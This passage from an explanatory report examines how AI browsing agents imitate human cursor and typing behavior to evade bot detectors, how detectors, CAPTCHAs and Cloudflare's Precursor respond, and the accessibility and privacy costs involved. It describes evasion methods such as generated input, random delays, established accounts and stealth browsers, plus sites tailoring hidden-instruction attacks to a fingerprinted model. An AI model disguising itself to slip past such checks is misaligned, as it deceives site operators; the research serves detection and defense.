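The 11 sessions are also too few to give a useful false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags one in five human sessions would still flag none of 11 independent sessions about 9% of the time, and repeated sessions by the same person aren't independent.

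### Reactions to a new field

AgentShield's changing form also records how long a visitor takes to respond when a new field appears. The imitating agent took 3.28 to 4.17 seconds, averaging 3.74. People took 2.15 to 9.02 seconds, averaging 4.72.

All of the agent's reaction times fall within the human range, so no cutoff on a single reaction would have caught it. It stands out only because its times vary so little. But those times came from five runs of the same program, while the human times came from six sessions and reflect differences between individuals. One person filling in several fields might be as regular as the agent. A fairer comparison would measure the variation within each visit, using forms that reveal many fields.

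Nilforushan and colleagues attribute the agent's 3.74-second delay when imitating people to planning. That may be only partly right, because the same agent took 0.03 seconds with default input. A language model can't inspect a new field and choose an answer that quickly, so the agent had probably decided on several steps in advance. If it also did so when imitating people, much of the delay came from moving the cursor and typing. The delay would still be a clue, and faster planning wouldn't remove it.

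### Why planning leaves traces

An AI browsing agent works in a loop. It captures the page as a screenshot or text, the language model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the agent captures the page again. The movement generator runs only after the model has chosen a target. In this invented example, an agent responds to a button that has just appeared.

| Time after the button appears (ms) | What happens | What determines the timing |
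|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | The agent captures the page | The automation software |
| 200–2,400 | The model chooses an action | The model and the server it runs on |
| 2,400–3,100 | The cursor moves to the button | The movement generator |
| 3,100–3,160 | The cursor rests on the button | The software that connects movement and click |
| 3,160–3,250 | The mouse button is down | The click settings |

Even a perfect movement generator would control only 700 of the 3,250 ms. It would not change the long wait before the movement.

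An agent's pauses may also vary differently from a person's. A person usually takes longer to respond to a page with three paragraphs of conditions than to one with a single "Continue" button. A model's response time depends on how much text it reads and produces, and on how busy its server is. Its pauses could therefore match a person's in average and spread but have little to do with what is on the page.

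A detector can also use an agent's choice of actions. Agents may differ in whether they open the search box immediately or scroll through the menu, and in whether they return to the previous page with the back button or a link. The movement generator receives the target after the agent has chosen it, so it can make the cursor's path more human but doesn't change where the cursor goes.

### Identifying the model from its actions

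An experiment that ignored cursor movement shows more clearly how much information these choices contain. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models the same browsing software and 1,050 tasks each, such as answering questions on Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script on the page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, selected fields and page changes. Since all the agents used the same software, most of the differences between them had to come from the models or the servers that ran them.

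The researchers reduced each visit to 41 features, including the typical time between events, the spread of click positions, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and the share of clicks on links. They then trained classifiers to identify the model.

The paper's headline F1 of up to 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one of the two sets of Wikipedia questions. Averaged over all 14 models, the best type of classifier reached 73% to 79%, depending on the tasks. Guessing would give about 7%, so the traces are informative, but the average is a better guide to typical performance than the 96%.

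Timing contributed most. The strongest clues on the Wikipedia questions included the variation in the time between events, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action. Some of these timing patterns may come from the server rather than the model. Performance stayed high when Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that ran three of the models, but they didn't vary the type of processor or the server's location.

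Identification also required a fairly long visit. The average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A login with a few clicks and two typed fields may end before it produces enough events for reliable identification.

The classifiers did worse under conditions they were not trained on. When trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on the other, they scored 41% or 50%, and on the equivalent shopping tests they scored 53% and 56%. When the researchers switched to different browsing software, performance fell almost to chance. Training on both kinds of software restored it to between 74% and 81%. The classifiers therefore recognize a model working through a particular program, and an update to either could require new training data.

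Recognizing a model that was absent from the training data was harder still. For Seed 2.0 Lite, the model behind the headline result, classifiers did worse than guessing on three of the four task sets. A classifier trained on its behavior identified it easily, but one trained without it tended to mistake it for a model in the training data.

None of these results shows that a site can tell an agent from a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed the site already knew the visitor was an agent, and they included no human visits. Two models can have clearly different rhythms that both fall within the range of human behavior. The experiment does show that planning leaves a recognizable trace that no cursor generator would remove, and a detector might be able to use it to distinguish agents from people.

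The researchers are more concerned that a malicious site could identify the language model behind an agent and tailor an attack to it. Models differ in which hidden instructions they will follow, so the site could show the ones most likely to work on that model.

### Would faster or more varied agents remove the signal?

A faster model makes it easier for an agent to imitate human timing, because software can add a delay but can't make a slow model answer sooner. If the model answers in half a second, the program can wait as long as a person would before acting. An agent that needs a minute to choose each action will look odd however its cursor moves, as with some of the phone agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. A fast agent that adds no delay is also easy to flag if it completes a long form before anyone could have read it.

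Random delays are the simplest way to add waiting, but they work only against a classifier that hasn't been trained on them. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the delays sharply reduced identification, but that the classifier largely recovered after being retrained on delayed visits.

Retraining can restore a classifier's accuracy partly because random delays raise both models' expected pause by the same amount. Suppose one model pauses for 2 seconds on average and another for 3, and a program adds a random delay of 0 to 5 seconds to every pause. Both averages rise by 2.5 seconds, so a classifier trained on the original values makes mistakes, but the averages still differ by 1 second. The added delay has a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds, so its average over 40 pauses has a standard error of about 0.23 seconds. If we ignore the variation in the models' own pauses, a retrained classifier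 could easily tell the models apart.

Drawing the delays from recordings of people would work better, as it did for the pause before the click. But if each delay is drawn independently, as in the simplest typing generators, its length won't depend on what the agent is doing. A convincing agent would wait longer when there was more to read, hesitate over difficult choices, and keep the same person's style throughout the visit. Nilforushan and colleagues leave reading pauses and delays between actions to future work.

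Varying an agent's actions is harder than adding random delays because the actions also have to complete the task. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead told the models to follow a fixed browsing procedure, which should make them behave alike. On a shopping task, the F1 of a classifier trained on behavior under the original instructions fell from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining raised it to 0.955. The starting score is well above the 74% for all 14 models on that task, so these numbers aren't comparable with the main results. But as with random delays, detection got worse and then recovered after retraining.

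In both experiments, the researchers supplied the labeled visits needed for retraining. A real site may record an agent that passes its existing detector as a person, then train the next detector on that wrong label. An attacker who often changes the agent's behavior could keep evading detection, even though a detector could learn to recognize each new behavior with enough examples.

People and agents may also share a visit. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behavior on sites protected by Cloudflare often shifts from human to agent and back. For example, a shopper might choose a product and leave the checkout to an assistant. A detector that averages over the whole visit would mix the shopper's movements with the agent's. Scoring shorter stretches would work better, though each stretch would provide less evidence.

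Nilforushan and colleagues suggest that a site could test for agents by slightly changing the interface during a movement, instead of waiting for an unusual rhythm to appear. Current agents look at the page, choose a target and act without looking again until they have finished. A person might adjust to the change while the agent continued toward the old target. A faster agent could check the page more often, leaving less time for such a change. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and they note that it would have to avoid flagging people with slow connections or assistive devices.

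## How quickly do behavioral features lose their power to discriminate?

No published study appears to have tracked the accuracy of one mouse or keyboard classifier on a live website for years. Researchers instead measure how much accuracy drops from one kind of attacker to the next, usually within a single paper. These comparisons can show that a detector fails against a learned generator, but not how soon real sites will face one.

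Results from separate papers, such as Acien and colleagues' easily detected GAN in 2020 and MouseGen in 2026, don't form a reliable timeline because the papers used different recordings and features. MouseGen's score depends so heavily on the recordings that changing the dataset can affect it as much as six years of progress.

Choudhary and colleagues describe the history of bot detection as a series of generations, in each of which designers assumed they already knew every kind of visitor. If that is right, accuracy probably drops suddenly when a new kind of visitor arrives, and a yearly rate of decline would mean little.

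Measuring this properly would require running two detectors side by side on fresh traffic every few months, one frozen and one retrained. A rise in the frozen detector's false-positive rate would suggest that people, browsers or the site had changed. A fall in its catch rate would be harder to interpret, but the gap between the two detectors' catch rates would show how much retraining could recover. Nilforushan and colleagues list repeated runs over time as future work.

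### Two years of detection in online games

The closest thing to a long-running record comes from online role-playing games, where bots collect valuable items for sale. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the publisher NC has run since late 2024. It uses each character's position, logged once a minute, to look for groups of four or more characters that move together for long periods, because one player could hardly control that many at once.

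NC retrains the model every week, on the day it updates its games, because new content changes where everyone goes. The operators don't first check whether performance has dropped, so after two years of operation there is no published curve showing how it declines. The accuracy figures come from four days of logs in February 2024, before the system went live.

The case still shows that a behavioral model can need frequent retraining even if no attacker adapts to it. A website that redesigns its checkout page has a similar problem, because the new layout changes how people move the mouse.

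### The limit for a single trace

Retraining can't improve a detector beyond a limit set by the overlap between human and generated input. The usual measure of that overlap is total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often people and the generator produce each kind of trace. TV is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no traces in common.

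In this invented example, a site records only whether the pause before a click is short, medium or long.

| Pause | People | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% |
| Long | 30% | 50% |

The differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply a standard result, Le Cam's lemma, to AI-written text, and the mathematics is the same for cursor movements. For any detector, the false-positive rate plus the share of bots it misses is at least 1 − TV. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of people passed and the share of bots caught, can therefore be at most

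(1 + TV) / 2

or 60% in the example. A detector that flags every long pause reaches this limit, since it passes 70% of people and catches 50% of bots.

The same lemma caps the catch rate at the false-positive rate plus TV. If the site accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 21% of these bots. Averaging this cap over all false-positive rates gives a limit on the ranking score:

ROC-AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

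With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.68. The best possible detector in the example reaches only about 0.62, because only certain kinds of difference allow a detector to reach the limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case that does. At a TV of 0.2 in that case, a fifth of the generator's output would be traces that no person makes, a fifth of people's traces would be ones the generator never produces, and the rest would match exactly.

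The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum TV from a measured ROC-AUC. The retrained classifier's ROC-AUC of 0.68 against KeyboardGen implies a TV of at least 0.20 between human and generated typing, and the 0.72 against MouseGen implies at least 0.25 for mouse movement. The true values may be higher, because the classifiers used only summary features, and extra information can raise TV but never lower it. A low ROC-AUC may therefore mean that the generator is good or that the detector ignored useful information.

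### Does replay converge on human behavior?

Zhu and colleagues analyze phone agents with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), the measure of difference used in GAN theory. The first of their three theorems restates the GAN result that even the best detector can only guess when JS is zero.

The second theorem concerns added randomness. Zhu and colleagues assume that an agent's unmodified swipes never match human ones, which puts the JS divergence between them at its maximum, log 2. If noise can turn an agent's swipe into any possible swipe, the divergence must fall below log 2. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the reduction, so even a tiny one would satisfy it.

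Zhu and colleagues apply this theorem to B-spline curves, which don't quite fit its assumption. For example, ten coordinates determine a curve with five control points, while a recorded swipe of 30 points has 60. Random control points can therefore produce only a small subset of the possible swipes. This is consistent with the experiment, in which XGBoost still classified at least 98% of swipes correctly after the researchers applied B-splines.

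The third theorem is about adapted human recordings. As the library of recordings grows without limit, even the best detector ends up guessing, on these assumptions:

- The detector's score changes gradually, by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the features. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.
- The features stay within a bounded range (more exactly, a compact space).
- The adapted recordings are a representative sample of human behavior, so rotating and scaling them does no damage.

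Real detectors can break the first assumption. XGBoost, one of the two learned classifiers in the experiments, has a score that changes in jumps. A site that compares visits with an archive breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because it can flag an exact copy and pass a movement that differs by a few pixels. A detector that already has every recording in a finite library can detect exact replay from it almost perfectly, however large the library is, because a new human movement would almost never match a stored one point for point.

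The third assumption is also doubtful, because the adapted swipes kept the agents' start and end points and scaling may have distorted their acceleration.

Convergence can also be slow. When data vary in d independent directions, with d above 2, the typical distance between a sample of N recordings and the full distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that distance then takes 2^d times as many recordings, which is 32 times as many for five directions and about 17 million times as many for 24, the number of features Zhu and colleagues measured. Many of those features are correlated, so the real figure is much lower, but it could still be very large.

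### How evidence adds up over a visit

The limit for one trace doesn't apply to a whole visit. Two distributions that overlap heavily on single traces overlap less on pairs of traces, and less again on groups of ten. For n independent samples, Chakraborty and colleagues give

TV = 1 − exp(−n × C + o(n))

where C, the Chernoff information, is above zero unless the two distributions are identical, and o(n) is a correction that grows more slowly than n. The TV for the whole visit therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast.

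The table shows what this could mean for the ROC-AUC of 0.68 against KeyboardGen. Its values are calculated rather than measured, and assume that the scores of people and bots follow normal distributions with equal variance. Under that assumption, the mean scores of the two groups are 0.66 standard deviations apart, and averaging n independent scores multiplies that separation by √n. The last two columns instead assume a correlation of 0.1 between any two scores from the same visit.

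| Traces | ROC-AUC, independent | Bots caught at 1% false positives, independent | ROC-AUC, correlated | Bots caught at 1% false positives, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 5% | 0.68 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.81 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 41% | 0.86 | 21% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 84% | 0.90 | 30% |
| 50 | >0.999 | 99% | 0.91 | 34% |

So a detector that was almost useless at a strict threshold catches most bots when it has 25 independent traces, but fewer than a third if the traces are even weakly correlated.

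Traces in one visit are not independent because the same hand, mouse and browser produce all of them. Someone who types with unusual regularity will do so in every sentence, so more traces repeat the same evidence. With a correlation of 0.1 between traces, even an endless visit provides no more evidence than ten independent traces. Errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone with a tremor or an unusual keyboard may look suspicious in every trace. Observing them for longer then only increases the detector's confidence in the wrong classification.

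Chakraborty and colleagues extend their analysis to dependent samples by grouping them, for example putting sentences on the same topic together. The number of samples needed then grows with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence within it. On a website, mouse movements toward successive fields of one form would be a natural group.

Dependence between traces can also help the detector. A person's traces share a style, so a generator that draws a new style for each sentence produces a visit that is too varied for one person. Adding up a separate score for each trace misses this, but a model that compares the traces with each other could detect it.

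The number of traces needed to detect a bot rises steeply as generators improve. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, it grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and generated traces, so halving TV quadruples it. This applies to the hard case, where small differences are spread over everything the generator produces. If instead 20% of its traces were ones no person could make, a run of 25 independent traces would contain at least one of them 99.6% of the time. An attacker therefore gains more by removing rare, glaring errors than by making typical movements slightly better.

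The number of traces a detector can collect also depends on what counts as a trace. The 0.68 is for typed texts, mostly full sentences, and few website visits include 25 of them. Visits produce more mouse movements, but MouseGen's scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across the three people in its test. Under the same normal model with independent traces, catching 84% of bots would take about four movements at a score of 0.88 and about 225 at 0.56.

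In an experiment on recognizing users, Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond (2018), in *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics*, pooled several mouse actions before deciding whether the account's owner had made them. With 13 actions, they reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the training part of their dataset. Pooling reached only 0.92 on the test part, which has very short sessions.

### What a detector learns from easy bots

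A site can accumulate evidence against a bot only if its detector gives at least some weight to the ways the bot's input differs from a human's. Nilforushan and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on human input and the output of rule-based tools, then running the classifiers on the output of their own learned generators.

| Training data | ROC-AUC on KeyboardGen | ROC-AUC on MouseGen |
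|---|---|---|
| People and rule-based tools | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| People and the learned generator itself | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The classifiers in the first row did well at their original task, scoring 0.97 or higher on typing against the rule-based tools. Those tools made such obvious errors that the classifiers could score well without learning anything subtler, and the learned generators don't make those errors. At 0.50, a classifier's score on one trace doesn't help tell whether the trace is human or generated, and averaging scores over a hundred traces usually doesn't help either.

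The second row shows that the difference was there all along. Nilforushan and colleagues call the recovered separation substantial, which is fair as a statement about the generators, but a 5% catch rate on a single typed text is of little use to a website. Retraining makes it worth collecting more traces but doesn't remove the need for them.

Transfer also failed for whole sessions. The researchers trained a detector on behavioral evidence and browser properties, leaving out one family of disguised browsers at a time. When they left out their own browser, the detector caught none of 12 sessions and had an ROC-AUC of 0.53. Other families were easier to detect. The false-positive rate in these tests ranged from 3.2% to 7.9%, and even the lowest rate is more than most sites would accept.

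The evidence is mixed on whether a defender could prepare by building a good generator first. DeAlcala and colleagues' detectors transferred well from typing forged by neural networks to simpler forgeries, but less reliably in the other direction, which suggests training on the strongest forgery available. But in Iliou and colleagues' experiment, a detector trained on one GAN missed most of the images from another GAN of the same design. A detector trained on a strong generator may learn that generator's quirks instead of how humans behave.

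### Which features last longest

How long a feature keeps distinguishing bots from people probably depends on how hard it is for an attacker to imitate. Without measurements over time, any ranking of features by how long they last is an inference from experiments in which the attacker improved.

Single averages are the easiest features to imitate, and they are the first to stop distinguishing bots from people. A programmer can set the mean hold time or the curvature of a path directly. When Zhu and colleagues' agents used adapted human swipes and longer taps in social media apps, the accuracy of detection based on the largest deviation from a straight line fell from 99.7% to 55%. Nilforushan and colleagues' agent matched people's average speed so closely that using this feature alone to tell them apart was no better than guessing.

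Combinations of features last longer, because an attacker has to get them all right. In that social media test, no single feature was more than 83% accurate, but with all 24, XGBoost reached 98% and a support vector machine reached 88%. Five to ten features were enough to detect unmodified swipes almost perfectly. But a model trained on human recordings learns combinations too, as KeyboardGen and MouseGen show. The attacker has to get a dataset and train the model, and large human datasets are free to download.

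Links between actions are easy to overlook because most generators produce one action at a time. But a particular link can lose most of its value within a single study, as the missing pause before a click did once Nilforushan and colleagues noticed it and copied human pauses. This group ranks above combinations of features only because an attacker has to find so many separate links, such as how long someone reads before scrolling or hesitates after a mistake. There is little evidence for this.

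Features that reflect choices over a whole task should stay useful longest, because changing those choices can interfere with the bot's goal. Zhu and colleagues' filler movements hid an agent's pauses but disrupted its tasks, and Lugoloobi and colleagues' retrained classifiers still recognized language models that had been given new browsing instructions. Zhu and colleagues expect detectors to shift from examining how a finger moves to checking whether the sequence of actions shows curiosity, distraction and indecision. A person who opens a page to pay a bill may show none of these, so such a detector could flag efficient users as bots.

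Games offer the best support for this last rank. Bot farms send characters out together because it is efficient, then have to pool the proceeds. Kim and colleagues looked at groups whose members had bought items at abnormally high prices, a common way to hand over game money. In one game, 79% to 81% of these groups had at least two members who had paid the account that received the most, compared with 1% to 2% of random groups of the same size. In another game, the figures were 70% to 75% and 17% to 18%. *Show Me Your Account* (2019), an earlier study of game bots, argues that financial records stay useful even when a bot plays like a person, because the bot can't avoid leaving them. On a website, the equivalent would be the tickets a visitor buys or the number of accounts they try to log in to.

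Lugoloobi and colleagues found, by shortening the visits, that these slower signals also take longer to appear. A feature that is hard to imitate can therefore still appear too late to protect a login page.

### A spent signal, or a more expensive one?

The argument that behavior no longer distinguishes bots from people is strongest for short visits by unknown users. Typing a password and clicking twice produces few traces, and the best generators leave little evidence in each. Detectors that had caught every default agent let through agents that imitated people when tested without retraining, and detectors trained on older tools did no better than guessing. Attackers can also improve their tools at any time, while a site needs labeled examples before it can retrain its detector.

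However, no generator tested so far has reached the theoretical limit where human and generated input are identical. Even MouseGen and KeyboardGen remained partly detectable after retraining, and small differences can add up. Training a model also needn't take much computing power. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on 1.5 million samples in under three and a half hours, without a graphics processor, on a server that costs about $10,000.

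Staff are the larger expense. At the strictest setting of NC's system, 91% of the groups it flagged in one game and 85% in the other met the company's criteria for bots. Those criteria include consistent behavior within the group, which overlaps with what the system detects, so an independent check might confirm fewer of them. A looser setting tripled the number of characters flagged but lowered the figures to 84% and 80%. NC almost always uses the strict setting because reviewing false alarms and handling wrongful bans costs more than catching the extra bots is worth. Staff also examine each group before banning anyone, which a website with millions of anonymous visits could not do.

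Longer observation also reduces privacy. Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond used mouse data to tell people apart, although they describe it as "not sensitive", in contrast to keystrokes, which can reveal what someone typed. A site that pools enough mouse movements to detect a good imitation may also have enough to recognize a visitor who has cleared their cookies or opened a second account.

Zhu and colleagues expect some detectors to also check whether behavior matches a particular user's history. That would make a stranger's recordings much less useful to an attacker, but the site would have to keep a behavioral profile of every customer. This check might also fail against an assistant running on the customer's own computer, which could record the same history and learn to imitate it.

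The second reading therefore applies much better to a bank or a game, where people log in for months and the operator can review suspicious accounts, than to a public page, where the detector has ten seconds to classify a visitor.

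## What do deployed defenses rely on when behavior can be imitated?

Commercial bot detectors combine mouse and keyboard data with evidence about the visitor's browser, network address and account. Vendors rarely publish how much each kind of evidence counts, so outside researchers can only change something about a visitor and see whether the verdict changes. The few tests of this kind suggest that at least one widely used service weights the account and browser far more heavily than cursor movement.

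### What changed the verdict

Ousat and colleagues put four defenses on login pages they had built. hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 can show the visitor a puzzle, while reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile normally assess the visitor in the background. Turnstile comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Of the 35,786 popular sites whose landing pages loaded one of the four, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3.

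Ousat and colleagues first hired seven solver services, which pass CAPTCHAs for a fee using software, human workers or both. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Each service made 100 attempts per page. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that offered to pass Turnstile also did so every time. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the services' success rates ranged from 0% to 63% and averaged 23%. Solvers work in their own browsers, which the researchers think have too little history to earn a good score.

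They then tested eight AI browsing agents, with 20 attempts per configuration, and ran four of them in several browser setups to find out what each defense responded to. reCAPTCHA v3's scores depended on whether the agent had a Google account with a long history of ordinary use and the matching browser profile. Without these, every agent scored 0.1, below the default threshold of 0.5. Successful visits scored between 0.7 and 1.0 when the agent had both, and the few failures happened because the agent didn't finish logging in. A newly created account made no difference.

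The four agents typed and clicked in different ways, and one could click without moving the pointer. Yet all four succeeded in at least 18 of 20 attempts with the established profile and in none without it, a difference that chance can't explain. Mouse and typing behavior therefore seems to have mattered little on these pages.

The account's age, the cookies and the browsing history all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show how a person would score without the profile. The test pages had little traffic, and Google might rely more on behavior at a busy shopping site, where it has more ordinary visits for comparison.

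The account had no effect on Turnstile's verdict, which depended on how the agent's software controlled the browser. One agent failed in every setup, which Ousat and colleagues attribute to its clicks arriving without any mouse movement. If they are right, Turnstile was checking whether the pointer moved, which is a much weaker test than whether it moved like a person's. But that agent differed from the others in other ways too, and the researchers didn't test whether adding mouse movement would change the verdict.

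The paper gives conflicting results for the invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2. According to the text, this version admitted every agent with the established profile, but according to the table, it rejected two of the four.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for reCAPTCHA v3, which ordinary automation scripts and most of the tested agents passed. The researchers ran the scripts from a university network, and they believe its good reputation explains why another defense let even very simple scrapers through. One agent failed reCAPTCHA v3 in "stealth" mode but passed in normal mode, and 98% of its stealth visits came from addresses that a reputation service had flagged as abusive. The network address may therefore have affected the result here, as the account did in the other experiment. Neither study varied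 only the cursor movement, so neither measured how much it affects the result.

### Reaching pages on live sites

Nilforushan and colleagues tested their agent, which used generated mouse and keyboard input, on a public benchmark of 80 short tasks on live websites that together used 11 kinds of defense. The agent reached the page in 71 tasks (89%). The best earlier agent in the benchmark's published results succeeded in 309 of 400 attempts (77%).

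This is weak evidence that behavioral scoring failed, because the benchmark counts a success once the agent has access to the page, without checking whether it completed its task. A site can use the browser and network address to decide whether to grant access before the visitor moves the mouse, and can still block the visitor at login or checkout.

Sites also base each verdict on all the evidence they have. Nilforushan and colleagues didn't repeat the live test with their generators switched off, so nobody knows how many of the 71 pages the agent would have reached with default input. The test can't show which evidence exposed the agent in the nine failures, five of which were on sites protected by PerimeterX or hCaptcha.

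The 77% is also hard to compare with the new result because the benchmark's creators ran the earlier agents on a different date and from a different kind of network, and the sites may have changed their defenses in between. The new agent's 95% confidence interval is 80% to 94%, so these differences in conditions are a more likely explanation for the gap than chance.

### Checking the browser and the behavior together

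On a site of their own, Nilforushan and colleagues could look at each kind of evidence separately. They built a detector that flags a visit if any of its three parts does:

- fixed rules that look for contradictions, such as a browser that reports one operating system in its requests and another to scripts on the page
- the random forest described earlier, which classifies the visitor's behavior
- a model that flags browser properties missing from a sample of people's browsers

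The detector caught 150 of 172 automated visits. The table gives the results for four of the setups, with 12 visits each.

| Browser | Input | Caught by the rules | Caught by behavior | Caught by the whole detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Chromium | Default | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ordinary Chromium | Generated | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The researchers' browser | Default | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The researchers' browser | Generated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

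Behavior was still useful here, since nothing else caught the researchers' browser when it used default input. An attacker who fixed both the browser and the behavior got through on all 12 visits, but 12 visits are too few to rule out a true catch rate well above zero for that combination.

The detector caught 150 of the 172 visits, but that rate depends on which visits the researchers included, so it doesn't predict the catch rate for real traffic. Twelve of the 150 were visits by CloakBrowser. Only the third part of the detector flagged them, because CloakBrowser's graphics and audio properties were absent from the human sample. That sample contained a few hundred records, so a property missing from it may still be normal on some people's computers.

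The whole detector's false-positive rate was 2.58%, all from four errors the random forest made on the records of Wang and colleagues' students. Those records don't come from visitors to the test site, and Nilforushan and colleagues also used them to set the detector's thresholds, so the rate for new people could be higher.

A detector based on browser properties can also learn to recognize particular computers instead of bots in general. In Wang and colleagues' data, the seven agents ran on seven devices. A model trained on that data had an ROC-AUC of 0.98 when the same devices could appear in training and testing. When they couldn't, its ROC-AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.77 for checks for contradictions.

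### Precursor and other vendors' claims

In July 2026, Cloudflare launched Precursor, a system that monitors a whole visit instead of one checkpoint. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to a site's pages. The script records pointer movement, keyboard activity, which part of the page has focus and whether the page is visible, and sends this data to Cloudflare at regular intervals. Cloudflare's servers then cross-check it. For example, pointer activity should fit the time the page was visible, and keyboard events should occur only when a text field has focus. A bot can't clear the record by reloading the page.

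Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation describes two modes. In "Monitor" mode, the system collects data without affecting the visitor. In "Armed" mode, it can change the visitor's bot score, cancel a pass the visitor has already earned and require another challenge during the same visit.

Elmore and Wolters argue that bots can look human in short bursts but that consistent human behavior over time is hard to imitate. This fits the mathematics of combining many traces, but they give no detection or false-positive rates. Their example bot moves in perfectly straight lines at the same speed each time, so much simpler detectors would also catch it. No outside researchers appear to have published a test of Precursor, so its accuracy against a learned generator is unknown.

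In a follow-up, Lee and Elmore reported 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages. The system is in wide use, but they don't report how many sites ran it in Armed mode. They also write that suspicious behavior often begins partway through a visit. But they describe no independent record of who was in control, so some of these apparent changes could be Precursor's errors.

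In October 2026, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, released a product that competes with widely used bot detection tools. In the company's own test, described in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026), six of those tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, and the new product caught at least 98.8%. The company named the six tools but didn't publish the number of visits, a list of the agents or the rate at which its product flags real people, and the 98.8% means little without that rate. The company may also have trained its product on agents like those in the test, which would put the other tools at a disadvantage.

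### Visitors who type or move unusually

Stricter behavioral checks are likely to cause the most trouble for people whose input differs from the average. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes a position paper warning that tests to separate people from bots may work badly for people with atypical timing, such as those with motor disabilities or visual impairments. *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (2022) similarly argues that biometric systems in general have higher error rates for outliers, among whom people with disabilities are overrepresented.

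Neither source measured the error rate of a bot detector, but a detector could mistake some people for bots. Someone who uses a screen reader may navigate a page by keyboard without touching the mouse. They may press Tab or the arrow keys when no text field has focus, which would fail Elmore and Wolters's example cross-check unless Cloudflare makes an exception for those keys. Dictation software and password managers can insert text without the usual key presses, much as some AI agents do.

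An average false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose 2% of a site's visitors use such tools, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is about 1.6%, but tool users make up 38% of the people wrongly flagged. Tool users would probably have the same problem on every other site that uses the detector.

A site can reduce the harm from false positives by giving suspicious visitors a puzzle instead of blocking them. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) recommends this for its own detector, which looks for contradictions between browser properties and sometimes flags real people, including some who use privacy tools. It also suggests storing the result in a cookie so that people don't solve puzzles repeatedly. A puzzle helps only the people who can solve it, and it won't stop an attacker willing to pay a solver service half a cent.

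### More data about everyone

A site that monitors whole visits has to record all its visitors, most of whom are people. CyberInsider called Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring in the visitor's browser, because Cloudflare adds the script to every page of a participating site. According to Elmore and Wolters, Precursor records typing rhythm but not which keys the visitor presses, and Cloudflare doesn't tie the data to user accounts or lasting profiles.

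These descriptions come from Cloudflare itself. Not recording which keys are pressed protects passwords and messages, but the research on authentication shows that typing rhythm can still help identify a person. Visitors therefore have to trust Cloudflare to handle the data as it says.

The extra data also gives no protection against some attackers. If a bot tries one stolen password and leaves, there is very little behavior to analyze, and a person who commits fraud by hand produces real human behavior.

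Trusting established accounts raises a different privacy problem, because people who avoid having a Google account or regularly clear their cookies have less history for Google to judge them by. Attackers can also obtain established accounts, and Ousat and colleagues point out that they can reuse each one, which makes the cost per visit small. Google can't simply demand rarer evidence, because ordinary people have to be able to supply it too.

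Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a device through attestation, in which the device provides cryptographic evidence that it is genuine. This would make trust harder to copy to another machine. It wouldn't stop an agent that runs on its owner's genuine phone, or an attacker who buys enough phones. It could also exclude people whose older or modified devices don't support attestation.

### Signed identities for agents

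Many agents have no reason to hide what they are. Interviewed in *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), Resemble AI's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, divides agents into three groups: those that declare what they are, those that neither declare it nor hide it, and those that disguise themselves as ordinary visitors. A site that wants to admit the first group needs to verify the declaration, because any program can send another program's name.

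*HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), still a draft in September, proposes a way for websites to verify an agent's identity. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a known web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and tells the site where to find the public key, which the site uses to verify the signature. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

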